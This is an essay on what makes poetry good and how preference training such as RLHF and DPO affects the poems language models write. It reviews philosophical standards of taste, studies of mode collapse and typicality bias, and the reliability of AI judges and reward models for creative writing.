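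Most objections to Porter and Machery's study concern its readers. Over 90% of the participants in the first experiment read poetry at most a few times a year, and two thirds didn't know their assigned poet at all. Jessica, who writes for a statistics blog at Columbia University and has a master's degree in experimental poetics, took a quiz based on the study's poems and got every answer right with little effort. She argues that experts value poetry that subverts language and defies expectations, whereas RLHF raters are not usually chosen for their expertise.

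One reply is that the more experienced readers in Porter and Machery's study did no better at spotting the chatbot's work, and a background in poetry made no difference in the Czech study either. This is weak evidence about experts, however, since only eight of the 126 Czech participants were professionals. Another reply, from the economist Tyler Cowen on the blog Marginal Revolution, is that people's poor taste doesn't much reduce the importance of the result. That is true if the question is what people will read, but a developer choosing raters also has to ask whether their taste is worth teaching to a model.

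Davis (2024), in *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal*, examined the chatbot's fifty poems and found no original thought, metaphor or phrase, with one arguable exception. One "imitation" of Dickinson began with a stanza she really wrote, and one of Chaucer was just the opening of *The Canterbury Tales*. Of the other 49 poems, 42 consisted entirely of four-line stanzas. A rule that attributed sonnets, single couplets and rhymed four-line stanzas to the chatbot would have sorted about 88% of the collection correctly, so the chatbot's poems were distinguishable from the human ones. Readers may have noticed the difference and drawn the wrong conclusion from it.

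Davis also thinks the choice of poets mattered. Most of the ten did not write for a mass audience, and Tennyson, Kipling, Robert Frost or Dorothy Parker might have done better against the chatbot. If so, the study compared difficult poems with easy ones as much as human poems with machine-written ones. Davis considers it close to an objective truth that the real Whitman poem is better than the imitation, but adds that it may be reasonable to prefer the imitation, which is cheerful and shallow.

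How easy a poem is to read can also affect how readers judge its other qualities. In *Characterizing Human-Likeness in AI Generated Poetry* (2026), 16 readers who knew English poetry tended to find the clearer poems more original, with a correlation of 0.68. The paper gives conflicting error rates elsewhere, so this figure needs confirmation. One might expect an original poem to be harder to predict, and often harder to follow. *What Makes Art Great?* describes a professor who blanked out words in a stanza of Philip Larkin's "The Whitsun Weddings" and asked students to guess them. The professor claimed that nobody ever guessed "hothouse" or "uniquely".

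Difficulty doesn't make a poem good either. Experts can mistake obscurity for depth, much as other readers can overrate a poem for being clear. People replying to Jessica point out that Larkin is moving without being avant-garde, and one of them suspects that poets published in The New Yorker remove words just to make their poems harder to follow. According to Jessica, W.H. Auden gave a prize to John Ashbery's first book and later admitted that he hadn't really understood it.

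The newsletter Read Max, in *What do "which is A.I.?" quizzes tell us?*, suggests that readers first guess which text is human and then prefer it for that reason, so these tests don't measure preference at all. In the ratings that Chen and colleagues analysed, readers scored a poem 0.89 points higher when they believed a person had written it, after allowing for differences between poems and readers. But they took 61% of the chatbot's poems and 55% of the human poets' poems for human work, a difference of six percentage points. Even if belief caused the whole 0.89 points, it would account for about 0.05 of the 1.12-point gap. A yes-or-no guess is a crude measure of suspicion, but most of the preference seems to have come from the poems themselves. This problem doesn't arise when one model wrote both poems in a pair and raters know it.

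### Enjoyment as the standard

One view is that if readers really enjoy the simpler poems more, those poems are better. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham held that, prejudice apart, the children's game of push-pin is as valuable as poetry if it gives as much pleasure. *LLMs and Literature* similarly counts writing as good if it makes a reader think or feel, even if a machine wrote it. Supporters of this view can argue that a critic's verdict also rests on enjoyment, but that of fewer people.

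On this view, developers should ask the people who will read the poems and give every reader the same weight. A greeting card company would be right to train on its customers' votes. But a majority vote isn't quite enough, because it leaves out how much each reader enjoyed the poem. Lisa Russ Spaar, a poetry professor quoted in the University of Virginia's *Do You Prefer AI Poems or Poets?*, thinks the result may simply be a matter of taste, with readers wanting different things from verse. If so, separate models for different readers would give more pleasure than one model trained for the majority.

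It also matters when raters report their enjoyment. If Porter and Machery are right that difficult poems reward study, some of the pleasure comes after the first reading, when a rater has moved on to the next pair. Someone who cares only about enjoyment could therefore want raters to reread two poems over a month before choosing between them.

### Hume's practised critics

In "Of the Standard of Taste" (1757), David Hume accepted that beauty depends on feeling but denied that everyone's feelings are equally good guides to it. For Hume, a good critic has sound sense and fine perception, has practised judging and comparing many works, and is free of prejudice. The standard of taste is the joint verdict of such critics. Hume also treated lasting admiration as a test, because fashion and envy fade. His example was Homer, who had pleased Athens and Rome two thousand years earlier and still pleased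 Paris and London.

Hume illustrated fine perception with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste a barrel of wine and call it good, but one detects a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron. Everyone laughs at them until the barrel is emptied and an old key on a leather strap is found at the bottom. A practised reader may likewise notice something real that others miss, such as that a poem's best line comes from Dickinson. But the key proves only that the tasters could detect iron, not that iron makes wine taste worse.

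A developer who agreed with Hume would hire a few practised readers and let them outvote thousands of others. That could change which texts win. The University of Michigan's *When AI learns an author's voice, even experts prefer it* (2026) describes a study by Chakrabarty and colleagues in which writing experts preferred human stories to those of a model working from simple instructions, while many everyday readers preferred the model's. After further training on authors' books, many experts preferred the model's stories too.

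The hard part is identifying the critics. If developers choose people who admire the right poems, they have already assumed which poems are better. Hume replied that whether someone has practice and good sense is a question of fact, which people can argue about like any other. Yet literary study alone doesn't seem to be enough. In the 1920s, the critic I.A. Richards gave Cambridge students thirteen poems without the authors' names. Davis, quoting George Orwell's summary, says they praised a bombastic piece by Alfred Noyes, and one compared it to Keats. Many were unmoved by a sonnet by John Donne, whose reputation was then at its height, and one student called a poem by Gerard Manley Hopkins the worst they had ever read.

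Even ideal critics would disagree about some poems. Hume allowed for harmless differences of temperament and age, and thought a reader might love Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty. A panel can therefore rule out incompetent poems and still disagree about the best ones.

### Kant's judgement without a rule

Immanuel Kant's *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790) distinguishes calling something pleasant from calling it beautiful. Someone who likes a certain wine can accept that it is pleasant only to them, while someone who calls a poem beautiful expects everyone else to agree and thinks those who don't are missing something. Kant argued that this expectation is legitimate because the pleasure comes from mental powers that all people share, not from a personal want. He also held that nobody can prove a poem is beautiful, since no rule or definition establishes that it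 is.

Two of Kant's examples are about poetry. If a reader doesn't enjoy a poem, quoting the rules of famous critics won't make it beautiful to them. A young poet who believes in a poem should not give it up merely because the public and friends dislike it. The poet may abandon it later, after more practice, but only if their own judgement changes.

For Kant, a vote of 60 to 40 for one poem doesn't show that the 40% are wrong. Critics have no special authority either, although practice may improve a person's judgement. A developer could use anyone as a rater who had read both poems attentively and had no stake in the result. It would make sense to ask raters which poem others ought to admire instead of which one they like. The labels would then record claims about beauty. Some might deserve more weight than their number suggests, but Kant offers no procedure for deciding which. A rubric wouldn't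 help, because Kant thinks no rule can prove that a poem is beautiful. A reward model is also a rule of a kind, so it could predict people's judgements well and still be unable to show that they were right.

### Robbins on particular poems

The scholar Hollis Robbins defines greatness in poetry without relying on votes. In her essay "LLM poetry and the 'greatness' question" (dated 7 January 2026 in *Poetry in humans and machines*, 2026), she describes a great poem as one about a specific person or moment in a particular culture, yet able to move readers far outside it. On this view, a prompt such as "a short poem about the sea in winter" is a poor start because it specifies no person, place or occasion. Raters would need to include people who know the culture, to judge whether the poem gets it right, and outsiders, to judge whether it moves them.

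Readers in a discussion on frontpage object to Robbins's definition. One treasures a hymn from the Rig Veda, an ancient Indian collection, but doubts that most people outside the cultures descended from that collection would ever relate to the hymn. The definition would exclude this hymn for failing to travel. Another reader suspects that Robbins built the definition to exclude machines. The definition also seems to exclude some poems that have travelled. William Blake's "The Tyger" isn't about a specific person or moment, and it has lasted for more than two centuries.

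The essay ends by suggesting a different test. In practice, Robbins writes, greatness is measured when tastemakers put poems in anthologies and later readers tear out the ones they love and tape them to their refrigerators. This is close to Hume's test, with ordinary readers making the final selection, and a machine's poem could pass it. *How long until AI writes a great poem?* reports that Cowen predicted models' poems would reach 8.8 out of 10 but perhaps never 10. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, answered that they would reach 10 and that people wouldn't care, because they value the fact that a person made the work. If he is right, no label given to an anonymous text can capture everything readers value in a poem.

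### When taste changes

Changing taste is a problem for all these standards. Hume thought it as absurd to rank John Bunyan with the essayist Joseph Addison as to call a molehill as high as a mountain, but many readers today would put Bunyan first. Hopkins died in 1889, but his friend Robert Bridges didn't publish the first collection of his poems until 1918. Richards's students read Hopkins about a decade later, while his style was still unfamiliar. A model trained on their labels would have learned to avoid the kind of poem that anthologies now routinely include.

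DPO's fixed labels record the labellers' taste at the time. The test of time can't correct this for new poems, because developers can't wait a century to label them. They could use poems that have already lasted as the chosen texts, but a model trained on those would learn what earlier generations came to admire. In a 2023 interview quoted in *Will AI have a taste all of its own?*, Robbins similarly argued that models can copy slang but can't invent it, and so always lag behind the culture.

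Language models may now be making taste change faster. Read Max observes that dashes and "not this but that" contrasts were signs of good prose five years ago and now make readers suspect a machine. If people want to prefer human writing, they may come to like rougher and stranger work as models get better at writing smoothly. Labels from 2023 would then reward a style that readers in 2026 have learned to distrust. Developers can collect new labels, but these would soon be out of date too.

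New labels also come from people who learned their taste from older poems. William Wordsworth argued in 1815 that a great and original writer has to create the taste by which readers enjoy the work. If he was right, readers will at first prefer other poems to a great and original one in most comparisons, and DPO will make a model less likely to write anything like it before their taste has had time to change.

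## What does preference training do to the poems a model writes?

Preference training tends to make a model's poems more pleasant and more alike. Researchers call this loss of variety mode collapse. After post-training, a model gives a few similar outputs where its base model would have given many different ones. This probably happens partly because raters like familiar text, but supervised fine-tuning also narrows what a model writes, and few experiments on poems separate the two causes.

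### A contest between a base model and its descendants

The most direct test on poems comes from West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*. They asked for four-line poems on everyday subjects from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model and two assistants built on it, Meta's Llama-Instruct and the Allen Institute's Tülu 3. Both assistants had gone through supervised fine-tuning as well as DPO. Meta also used rejection sampling, in which a model trains on the best of several answers it has written, and the Allen Institute also used reinforcement learning.

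West and Potts took five poems from each model on each of four subjects (coffee, sleep, weather and smartphones). Online raters compared the 15 poems on each subject in pairs, with separate contests for which poem was more original, which was more pleasant, and which they preferred. Each of the 12 contests had 60 comparisons, for a total of 720. West and Potts used a variant of the Bradley–Terry model to turn the choices into rankings.

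| Contests won (out of four) | Base model | Llama-Instruct | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most original | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Most pleasant | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Preferred | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The base model won all four originality contests. If every poem had an equal chance, that would happen about 1% of the time, so luck is an unlikely explanation. The base model also lost all four pleasantness contests, but this result is weaker because it would happen by chance about 20% of the time. Its poems were the least preferred overall, with a median rank of 10.5 out of 15.

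Raters' preferences had almost no correlation with originality (an average rank correlation of −0.08) but some with pleasantness (0.34). With only 15 poems per contest, an average of four such correlations would typically fall about 0.13 from zero by chance, so the originality figure is indistinguishable from zero, while the pleasantness figure probably isn't. Each poem appeared in only about eight comparisons per contest, which makes the rankings rough and may hide stronger links. Training a model on these preferences would reward pleasantness to some extent but would not reward originality.

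In the paper's appendix, all five of Llama-Instruct's coffee poems contain the phrase "lifting fog", and all five of its sleep poems begin with "Softly". By contrast, one of the base model's coffee poems tempts each drinker to add "a drop of poison, a bitter unrequited love". Another, which won the originality contest, describes caffeine reaching the brain's receptors and ends "wake up brain!"

That winner is odd rather than good, and the raters may have set a low bar for originality. The poem about sleep that they rated most original began "Sweet sleep, how soothing is thy receding power", which sounds like a minor nineteenth-century poet. Ten of the 15 poems in each contest came from assistants that wrote much alike, so a poem could seem original just by differing from them. Four lines also leave little room for anything a longer poem might do well.

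### Typicality bias

Why would raters' choices push a model towards "lifting fog"? Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, blame typicality bias, the tendency of raters to favour familiar, predictable text when quality is equal. Psychologists have long known that people come to like things they have met before, and that they judge easily processed text to be truer and better. Zhang and colleagues add this tendency to the score that a reward model learns:

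> score(y) = true quality(y) + α × log ref(y) + a term that depends only on the prompt

Here ref(y) is the probability that a base model gives to the text. A base model has learned from an enormous amount of writing, so this probability roughly measures how familiar the text is. The number α is the strength of the bias. When α is positive, raters give a text extra credit for being familiar, and they ignore familiarity when it is zero.

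To estimate α, the researchers used HelpSteer, a collection of assistant answers that people had rated separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with the same correctness rating, the more predictable answer tended to be rated more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 using one base model to measure predictability and 0.65 using another, each with a standard error of 0.07. These estimates mean that an answer one standard deviation more predictable than its rival had about a 59% chance of being rated more helpful, instead of 50%.

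They also looked at four preference datasets, including the Reddit summaries that Stiennon and colleagues collected. The chosen text was the more predictable one in roughly 54% to 62% of pairs, depending on the dataset and the base model. GPT-4, rather than people, labelled one of the datasets.

### From a slight bias to a narrow model

A bias this small could still have a large effect, because training applies it to every text the model might write. The best model under both RLHF and DPO multiplies each text's reference probability by exp(score(y) / β), apart from a constant. If the score contains α × log ref(y), this factor contains ref(y) raised to the power α/β. Multiplying it by the reference probability gives

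> best p(y) is proportional to ref(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(true quality(y) / β)

The last factor is the same for all texts of equal quality, so among them training raises the reference model's probabilities to a power above 1 and rescales them to add up to 1. This makes common texts more common and rare ones rarer.

Suppose a model can write only three poems about the sea, all equally good, and the reference model writes them 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. Raising these probabilities to a power of 2 gives 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, which add up to 0.38. Dividing each by the total gives about 66%, 24% and 11%. The model now writes the first poem about two times out of three, even though no reader thought it better than the others.

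| Power | First poem | Second poem | Third poem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no bias) | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| 1.19 | 53% | 29% | 18% |
| 2 | 66% | 24% | 11% |
| 6.7 | 97% | 3% | 0.2% |

Zhang and colleagues estimated α at 0.57 from the average log-probability per token, whereas the derivation uses the log-probability of the whole text. For a poem of thirty tokens, the average is a thirtieth of the total, so with β at 0.1 the same bias corresponds to a power of only 1.19, and for longer texts the power would be closer still to 1. Putting 0.57 into the formula without this conversion would give a power of 6.7 and an almost complete collapse. The derivation therefore gives the direction of the effect, but the experiment doesn't establish that the effect is large enough to account for what happens to poems.

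The main estimate may not apply to poems, because it comes from assistant answers and nobody has matched poems for quality in the same way. Even when two assistant answers are equally correct, the more predictable one may be better organised or easier to follow, and a rater who prefers it for that reason isn't showing a bias. Whether raters are rewarding quality or predictability matters more in poetry, since a predictable phrase is often a cliché. Ordinary readers in Porter and Machery's study preferred the chatbot's easier poems, which suggests that the preference for predictable text extends to verse, but the study didn't measure predictability.

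### Lighthouse keepers

If preference training only sharpened the base model, the subjects a trained model writes about most should already be common in the training data. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, report a case that doesn't seem to fit. They asked four assistants from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute to write a story, with no further instructions, and collected 20,000 responses. Just over half featured a lighthouse, more than a quarter had a character called Elias, and 88% contained at least one of 11 such words.

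The name Elias occurred about 2,400 times per million words in the models' stories, compared with about 3 in published novels and 4 in the web fiction that Olmo 3 learned from. It occurred about 53 times per million words in the stories used for Olmo 3's post-training. Fewer than 4% of those stories contained any of the 11 words. The proportion was 3% in the supervised fine-tuning data, 8% in the DPO data and 11% in the reinforcement learning data.

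A small number of examples late in training may therefore have had a large influence. Hamilton and Mimno speculate that training steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult content, which are common in the other stories, and leaves the lighthouse keepers as the safe option. But they counted only the chosen texts in the preference pairs. If the rejected texts contained just as many lighthouses, DPO on those pairs would not explain why the model favours them. They also didn't ask a base model for stories, so they can't rule out that Elias was already a likely answer to that request.

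### Which stage narrows the writing?

Supervised fine-tuning, which developers usually run before preference training, also reduces variety. To measure how much, researchers take several texts a model wrote for the same prompt, convert each into a list of numbers representing its meaning or style, and calculate how far apart the lists are.

Zhang and colleagues did this for poems at each stage of Tülu 3's training, asking the models to continue openings from a poetry website. The base model scored 45.4% for diversity. Supervised fine-tuning brought this down to 20.8%, and DPO to 10.8%. Most of the loss came during supervised fine-tuning, but DPO still removed about half of the remaining diversity.

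Other studies divide the loss of variety differently between supervised fine-tuning and DPO. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) followed two seven-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3 across 15 tasks, including story writing. The reasoning version learned from answers written by two other models and lost well over half its variety during supervised fine-tuning. The conversational version learned from a broader mixture of answers and lost much more to DPO. *Narrative Flattening* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave a larger Olmo model the openings of published stories and compared the endings it wrote. Supervised fine-tuning had a small effect on the endings, and DPO had a large one.

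| Variety left, as a share of the base model's | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Poems, Tülu 3 (Zhang and colleagues) | 46% | 24% |
| 15 tasks, Olmo 3 for reasoning (Karouzos and colleagues) | 38% | 34% |
| 15 tasks, Olmo 3 for conversation (Karouzos and colleagues) | 62% | 39% |
| Story endings, larger Olmo (*Narrative Flattening*) | 83% | about 40% |

The measures differ, so the rows can't be compared closely. Only the first row is about poems, and the figures in the last come from the New Yorker stories in the study. The order of training also makes DPO's share of the lost variety hard to judge, because DPO can remove little more from a model that has already lost most of its variety. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study by Liu in which supervised fine-tuning preserved variety and DPO reduced it. But *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse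 and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that supervised fine-tuning can increase or reduce variety, depending on the model and the data.

West and Potts also tested the stages separately, though not with poems. In one test a model had to choose a hiding place while its opponent searched the most likely one, so the best strategy was to be unpredictable. The base model's win percentage minus its loss percentage was 51. This fell to 6 after supervised fine-tuning and to −30 after DPO. Both stages made the model more predictable, by similar amounts.

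The Olmo results are hard to explain by typicality bias alone. In many of Olmo 3's preference pairs, the chosen answer was the larger model's, so raters' liking for familiar text could have affected those pairs only indirectly, through the earlier training of the models that wrote the answers. DPO can also narrow a model's output in other ways, such as by magnifying small majorities when β is low.

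*Narrative Flattening* gives the fullest account of how this narrowing affects literary prose. The study compared models' endings for 3,023 New Yorker stories with the real ones. About 20% of sentences in the human endings expressed conflict, compared with 47% in the base model's endings and 7.5% in the fully trained model's, which used neutral narration instead. The trained model also wrote in nearly the same style whether it was continuing a New Yorker story or an amateur one from a website. The New Yorker stories lost the most because their style was furthest from the model's own. The study covered only short fiction, so we don't know whether the same happens to literary poems.

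More variety isn't always an improvement. In the study by Karouzos and colleagues, an AI judge preferred the trained models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. Another version of Olmo 3, trained without supervised fine-tuning or DPO, kept nearly all of the base model's variety, but its stories beat the base model's only about half the time. A base model's output is varied partly because some of it is bad. The trained reasoning model used a wider range of words and phrases than the base model, but its stories were more alike in meaning, so checking only for repeated phrases would miss the problem.

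### Asking for several poems at once

To test whether training has destroyed the missing variety or only hidden it, Zhang and colleagues changed the prompt, a method they call verbalized sampling. The user asks for five poems instead of one, each with a probability. In a stronger version, the user asks only for poems with a probability below 10%.

The idea follows from their account of mode collapse. A collapsed model gives the most typical response to any request. A request for one joke about coffee gets the most typical joke, while a request for a set of jokes with their probabilities gets the most typical set, which reflects the range of jokes in the model's pretraining data. In one check, they asked Claude 4 Sonnet for American states with probabilities, and the numbers were close to how often each state appears in a large collection of web text.

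The prompt can greatly change the stories a model writes. When asked to continue the words "Without a goodbye", one model repeatedly wrote about a woman called Elara who had vanished from her side of the bed. When prompted with verbalized sampling, it wrote about an email from an old friend, the last star going out, and a disc jockey who collapsed mid-song.

Across poems, stories and jokes, the method increased measured diversity by 1.6 to 2.1 times. An AI judge rated the quality of the poems about the same as before, although smaller models sometimes wrote worse ones. Larger models gained 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity as smaller ones. People also noticed the difference when they rated how dissimilar pairs of texts were, on a scale from 1 to 4:

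| | One at a time | Five in a list | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all the gain came from asking for a list, perhaps because the model could avoid repeating jokes already on it. For poems, the probabilities seem to matter more. Even then, the average pair of poems was closer to "somewhat similar" than to "somewhat dissimilar".

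The results from Tülu 3 are the best evidence that training suppresses the variety rather than removing it. After DPO, verbalized sampling produced poems with about 67% of the base model's diversity, compared with 24% for ordinary requests. A prompt can't restore what is no longer in the model, so much of the variety must have survived training. The remaining third may be gone, or a better prompt might recover it. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes made when the model writes cannot solve the problem alone, but they tested only stopping the model from reasoning before it answered, not asking it for several answers.

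Neither measure assesses whether the recovered poems are any good, and five poems about different things can all be dull. Most people ask for only one poem, so they will still get the usual one, even from a model that can write an unusual one with further prompting.

### The decline and partial return of model poetry

The essayist Gwern has recorded these changes across several generations of models. In *'The Fourth Truth Of Pain' Graveyard*, Gwern describes trying since 2022 to get a model to finish William Empson's 1930 poem "This Last Pain" from its first two stanzas. The early GPT-3 models could not rhyme reliably and often strayed from the poem. One attempt by davinci-001 turned into a false biography in which Empson buries a box of poems in a school garden. But the same model also wrote lines such as "The past is but a picture, and the future / A map of unexplored territory."

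In November 2022, OpenAI released models that could rhyme. Gwern was delighted at first, but gradually realised that they could only write rhyming poems. The earlier models' poems had been dark and inventive, while the new ones were as sentimental as greeting cards. In a typical davinci-003 ending to Empson's poem about the damned, the sufferer rises "on wings of grace" to "a life of perfect love", which doesn't suit the subject. Gwern gave up on the project for about three years.

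In *Generative AI mode collapse*, Gwern adds that such models would refuse to write unrhymed poems or would slip back into rhyme when given unrhymed lines to continue. GPT-4.5 still did something similar in the Czech experiment described earlier, adding rhymes to free verse. Gwern thinks the problem lasted because the first poem a user sees is usually better than a base model's would have been, and only someone who reads many of them notices that they are the same. Developers also trained new models on ChatGPT's writing, which passed its habits to models with no preference training of their own.

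Gwern blames RLHF. DPO can't be the original cause, because Rafailov and colleagues didn't publish it until 2023. The two methods use the same kind of labels and have the same optimal model, so the history is still relevant to DPO. But the history is one reader's judgement of one poem, and each new model differed from the last in more than its preference training.

According to Gwern, good poems began to return in late 2024 and 2025. Gwern thinks the most important causes were reasoning models and developers' deliberate efforts to reduce mode collapse, though larger and more capable models also helped. Reasoning models can draft and revise before they answer, which lets them move away from their first, blandest idea.

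Gwern finished the Empson poem in late 2025 using several models. The prompt asked for ten different ways to continue the poem, a critique and rating of each, a draft of the best one, and at least two rounds of line-by-line revision. Gemini 3 Pro produced the winning idea, and Kimi K2 Thinking selected it. Asking for ten directions before choosing one resembles verbalized sampling, so some of the recovery may be due to the prompt rather than to the newer models.

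### How good are model poems now?

In *POEMetric*, Li, Wang and Wilkinson (2026) make the broadest comparison with human poets. They collected 203 English poems in seven fixed forms, such as sonnets, ballads and villanelles, and asked 30 models to write a poem with the same form and theme as each one. Gemini 2.5 Pro then scored all the poems from 1 to 5. The human poems averaged 4.22 for overall quality, and those of the best model, DeepSeek-R1, averaged 3.20.

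The models did well on qualities that a rule can check, with the best scoring 4.99 for keeping to the theme and 4.26 for following the form. They fell furthest behind the human poems on idiosyncrasy, meaning signs of an individual author, where the human poems scored 3.95 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 2.17. A model that had lost much of its variety would probably do badly on this measure.

Gemini recognised 39% of the human poems, by either the text or the poet's style, so it wasn't a fair judge. As a check, seven human experts, including professional poets and professors, scored a sample of 58 poems. They gave lower scores than Gemini but found almost the same gap between human and model poems, with 3.46 for the human poems and 2.40 for DeepSeek-R1's. They recognised only one of the 13 human poems in their sample, so familiarity can't explain much of their preference. The gap therefore looks real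 for these models and forms.

The comparison also favoured the poets because editors had already selected their poems for the websites of the Poetry Foundation and the Academy of American Poets, while each model had a single attempt with a simple prompt. The test left out free verse, in which a habit of rhyming would do the most harm. The models date from 2025 or earlier, before the ones Gwern used to finish the Empson poem.

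These scores don't isolate the effect of preference training. *POEMetric* compares people with finished assistants and includes no base models, so the gap could come from any stage of training, from the simple prompt, or from the model's having no life of its own to write about. The results cast some doubt on Gwern's view that reasoning restored the quality of models' poetry. DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model, but GPT-4o and the older GPT-4 both ranked above OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3-mini.

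Later studies of newer models mostly test whether a poem seems human rather than whether it is good. Oddi and Scardapane (2026), in *Authorship attribution and aesthetic evaluation of AI poetry*, showed Japanese haiku by people and by a range of models to students in Tokyo. The students tended to think a person had written the haiku they rated highly for fluency, coherence and poetic quality, but those ratings didn't predict whether the students were right.

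Careful guidance can produce better poems than a model writes by default, as it did with GPT-5.2 in *Detecting and Guiding LLM-Generated Korean Poetry with Interpretable Form-level Features*. *Creating a digital poet* describes a seven-month poetry workshop in which a language model received expert criticism in its prompt and was never retrained. The model then wrote a book of poems, which a commercial publisher brought out.

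## Can an AI judge supply the labels?

AI judges can often tell a very good text from a very bad one, but they are much less reliable when comparing two competent texts by the same model, as DPO often requires. Their mistakes also follow patterns, so a model trained on their labels can learn those mistakes.

Developers use automatic labels because human ones are expensive. *StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026), a project on judging stories, paid about $10,000 for people to check 1,133 sets of four stories, or roughly $9 a set. At that price, labels for 100,000 training pairs would cost nearly $900,000, so the researchers produced those labels automatically.

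The labels can come from an ordinary reward model, from a generative reward model that gives reasons before its judgement, or from an AI judge, which is a general language model asked which text is better.

### Pairs with no errors to find

Reward models reach about 95% accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test in which the worse answer often contains a factual error or something unsafe. *Beyond Correctness*, revised in January 2026, presents WritingPreferenceBench, a test without such clues. Its 1,800 pairs of texts (1,200 in English and 600 in Chinese) include poems, stories, speeches and product reviews. Twenty language models wrote the texts, and an automatic filter removed about 15% of them for bad grammar, factual errors or ignoring the prompt.

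Raters with eight hours of training scored the remaining texts from 0 to 3, where 2 meant competent but predictable and 3 meant creative enough to publish. A pair entered the test only if at least two of three raters ranked the same text higher and the scores differed by at least one point.

On average, the ordinary reward models agreed with the raters on 52.7% of pairs, and the AI judges on 53.9%. Guessing would give 50%. The best generative reward model reached 81.8%.

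| Agreement with raters | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| *Ordinary reward models* | | |
| AceMath-7B | 46.8% | 53.5% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 62.6% | 55.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | 53.1% | 52.0% |
| Skywork-Gemma-2-27B | 46.8% | 51.2% |
| *Generative reward models* | | |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | 56.8% | 50.3% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | 62.5% | 62.6% |
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | 81.8% | 73.3% |
| *Two of the 14 AI judges* | | |
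| Doubao-1.5-Pro | 68.7% | 62.5% |
| OpenAI o3 | 48.1% | 42.0% |

The three generative reward models average about 65% accuracy across both languages. The paper's summary gives 81.8% as the accuracy of generative reward models in general, but that is the score of one model in one language.

The figure for ordinary reward models also has problems. One of the four models, AceMath, was built to assess mathematics, and its English results match Skywork-Gemma's in seven of the eight genres and differ by one point in the other, which suggests a copying error. Leaving out both models' results raises the average only to about 55%, so the main finding still holds. But the average obscures RM-Mistral's 62.6% in English, which is far too high to be luck on 1,200 pairs.

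The labels are less certain than the strict procedure suggests. When three raters choose between two texts, two always agree, so the two-out-of-three rule excludes pairs only because these raters gave scores and could rate both texts the same. Even with this rule, a majority of three often backs the less popular text when readers are closely divided. The required gap in scores probably removed many such pairs. In English, the chosen texts averaged 2.9 and the rejected ones 1.6. The raters therefore saw a clear difference, but most judges still did badly.

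The pairs were also less closely matched for length than the paper claims. The chosen English texts averaged 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840, although a few very long texts account for much of the gap. A model could gain some accuracy just by picking the longer text in each pair.

The test includes too few poems to support firm conclusions about poetry. Nearly all the English poetry scores are multiples of 4%, and nearly all the Chinese ones are multiples of one eleventh. This implies about 25 English pairs and 11 Chinese pairs, although the paper gives a minimum of 20 per category. AceMath's 18.2% on Chinese poems, which the paper calls a catastrophic failure, would then be two right out of 11. Random guessing would do that badly about 3% of the time, and the reward models' results include 112 category scores.

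The AI judges averaged about 65% on the English poems, their best result in any English genre. There were too few pairs to show that poems are easier to judge than stories, but the results don't suggest that they are harder. The best generative model chose correctly in 92% of the pairs, or about 23 out of 25, which luck can't plausibly explain.

### Learning from Reddit votes

*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) avoids the cost of hiring raters by using existing votes from the Reddit forum r/WritingPrompts, where people post stories in response to a prompt and readers vote for the ones they like. It contains 43,827 training pairs from stories posted before 2023 and 2,480 test pairs from later ones. In each pair, the story with more votes counts as the better one.

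Raw vote counts are a poor guide to which story readers preferred, because a story posted earlier has more time to collect votes. Fein and colleagues therefore kept a pair only if the story with more votes was posted later. They also required at least ten votes for each story and a clear lead for the winner, then removed pairs until the longer story won only half the time. The filtering mattered more than the amount of data. A small reward model trained without the rule about posting times levelled off at 65% accuracy, even with far more pairs.

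The best reward models trained on the filtered pairs agreed with the votes 78% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best AI judge, reached 73%, and small open models used as judges scored between 56% and 66%.

Reddit users vote on each story separately, so the people who voted for one story may never have opened the other. Fein and colleagues note that social motives also affect voting. Some of the labels may be due to chance. The narrowest leads in the data were about 14 votes to 10, and if two equally popular stories received 24 votes between them, more than half the time one would lead by at least that much.

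The votes also reflect the taste of one forum. If its users resemble Reddit's as a whole, they are disproportionately male, educated and middle-aged. Fein and colleagues read 50 of the pairs and found that winners often had a surprising twist, a clever punchline or wordplay. A model trained on these votes learns what this audience enjoys in a short story, which may be of little use for judging an elegy.

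The trained reward model did much worse on stories by language models. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and the reward model picked the best and worst for each prompt. When 46 people compared these pairs, they chose the story picked as best 57% of the time and the one picked as worst 41% of the time. Claude's choices agreed with theirs no better than chance.

The test should have been easy, since it compared the top-ranked and bottom-ranked of 64 stories. Disagreement between readers limits how high the figure could be, and stories by two related models may be very similar. But DPO pairs often contain machine-written texts, so 57% is a better guide than 78% to how useful the labels would be.

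### Architecture or training data?

*Beyond Correctness* concludes that judging creative writing probably requires a model that reasons before it decides, but its results only weakly support this. Two of the generative models, both from the RM-R1 series and with seven billion parameters, scored 25 points apart in English. Among the AI judges, the ability to reason had almost no correlation with accuracy.

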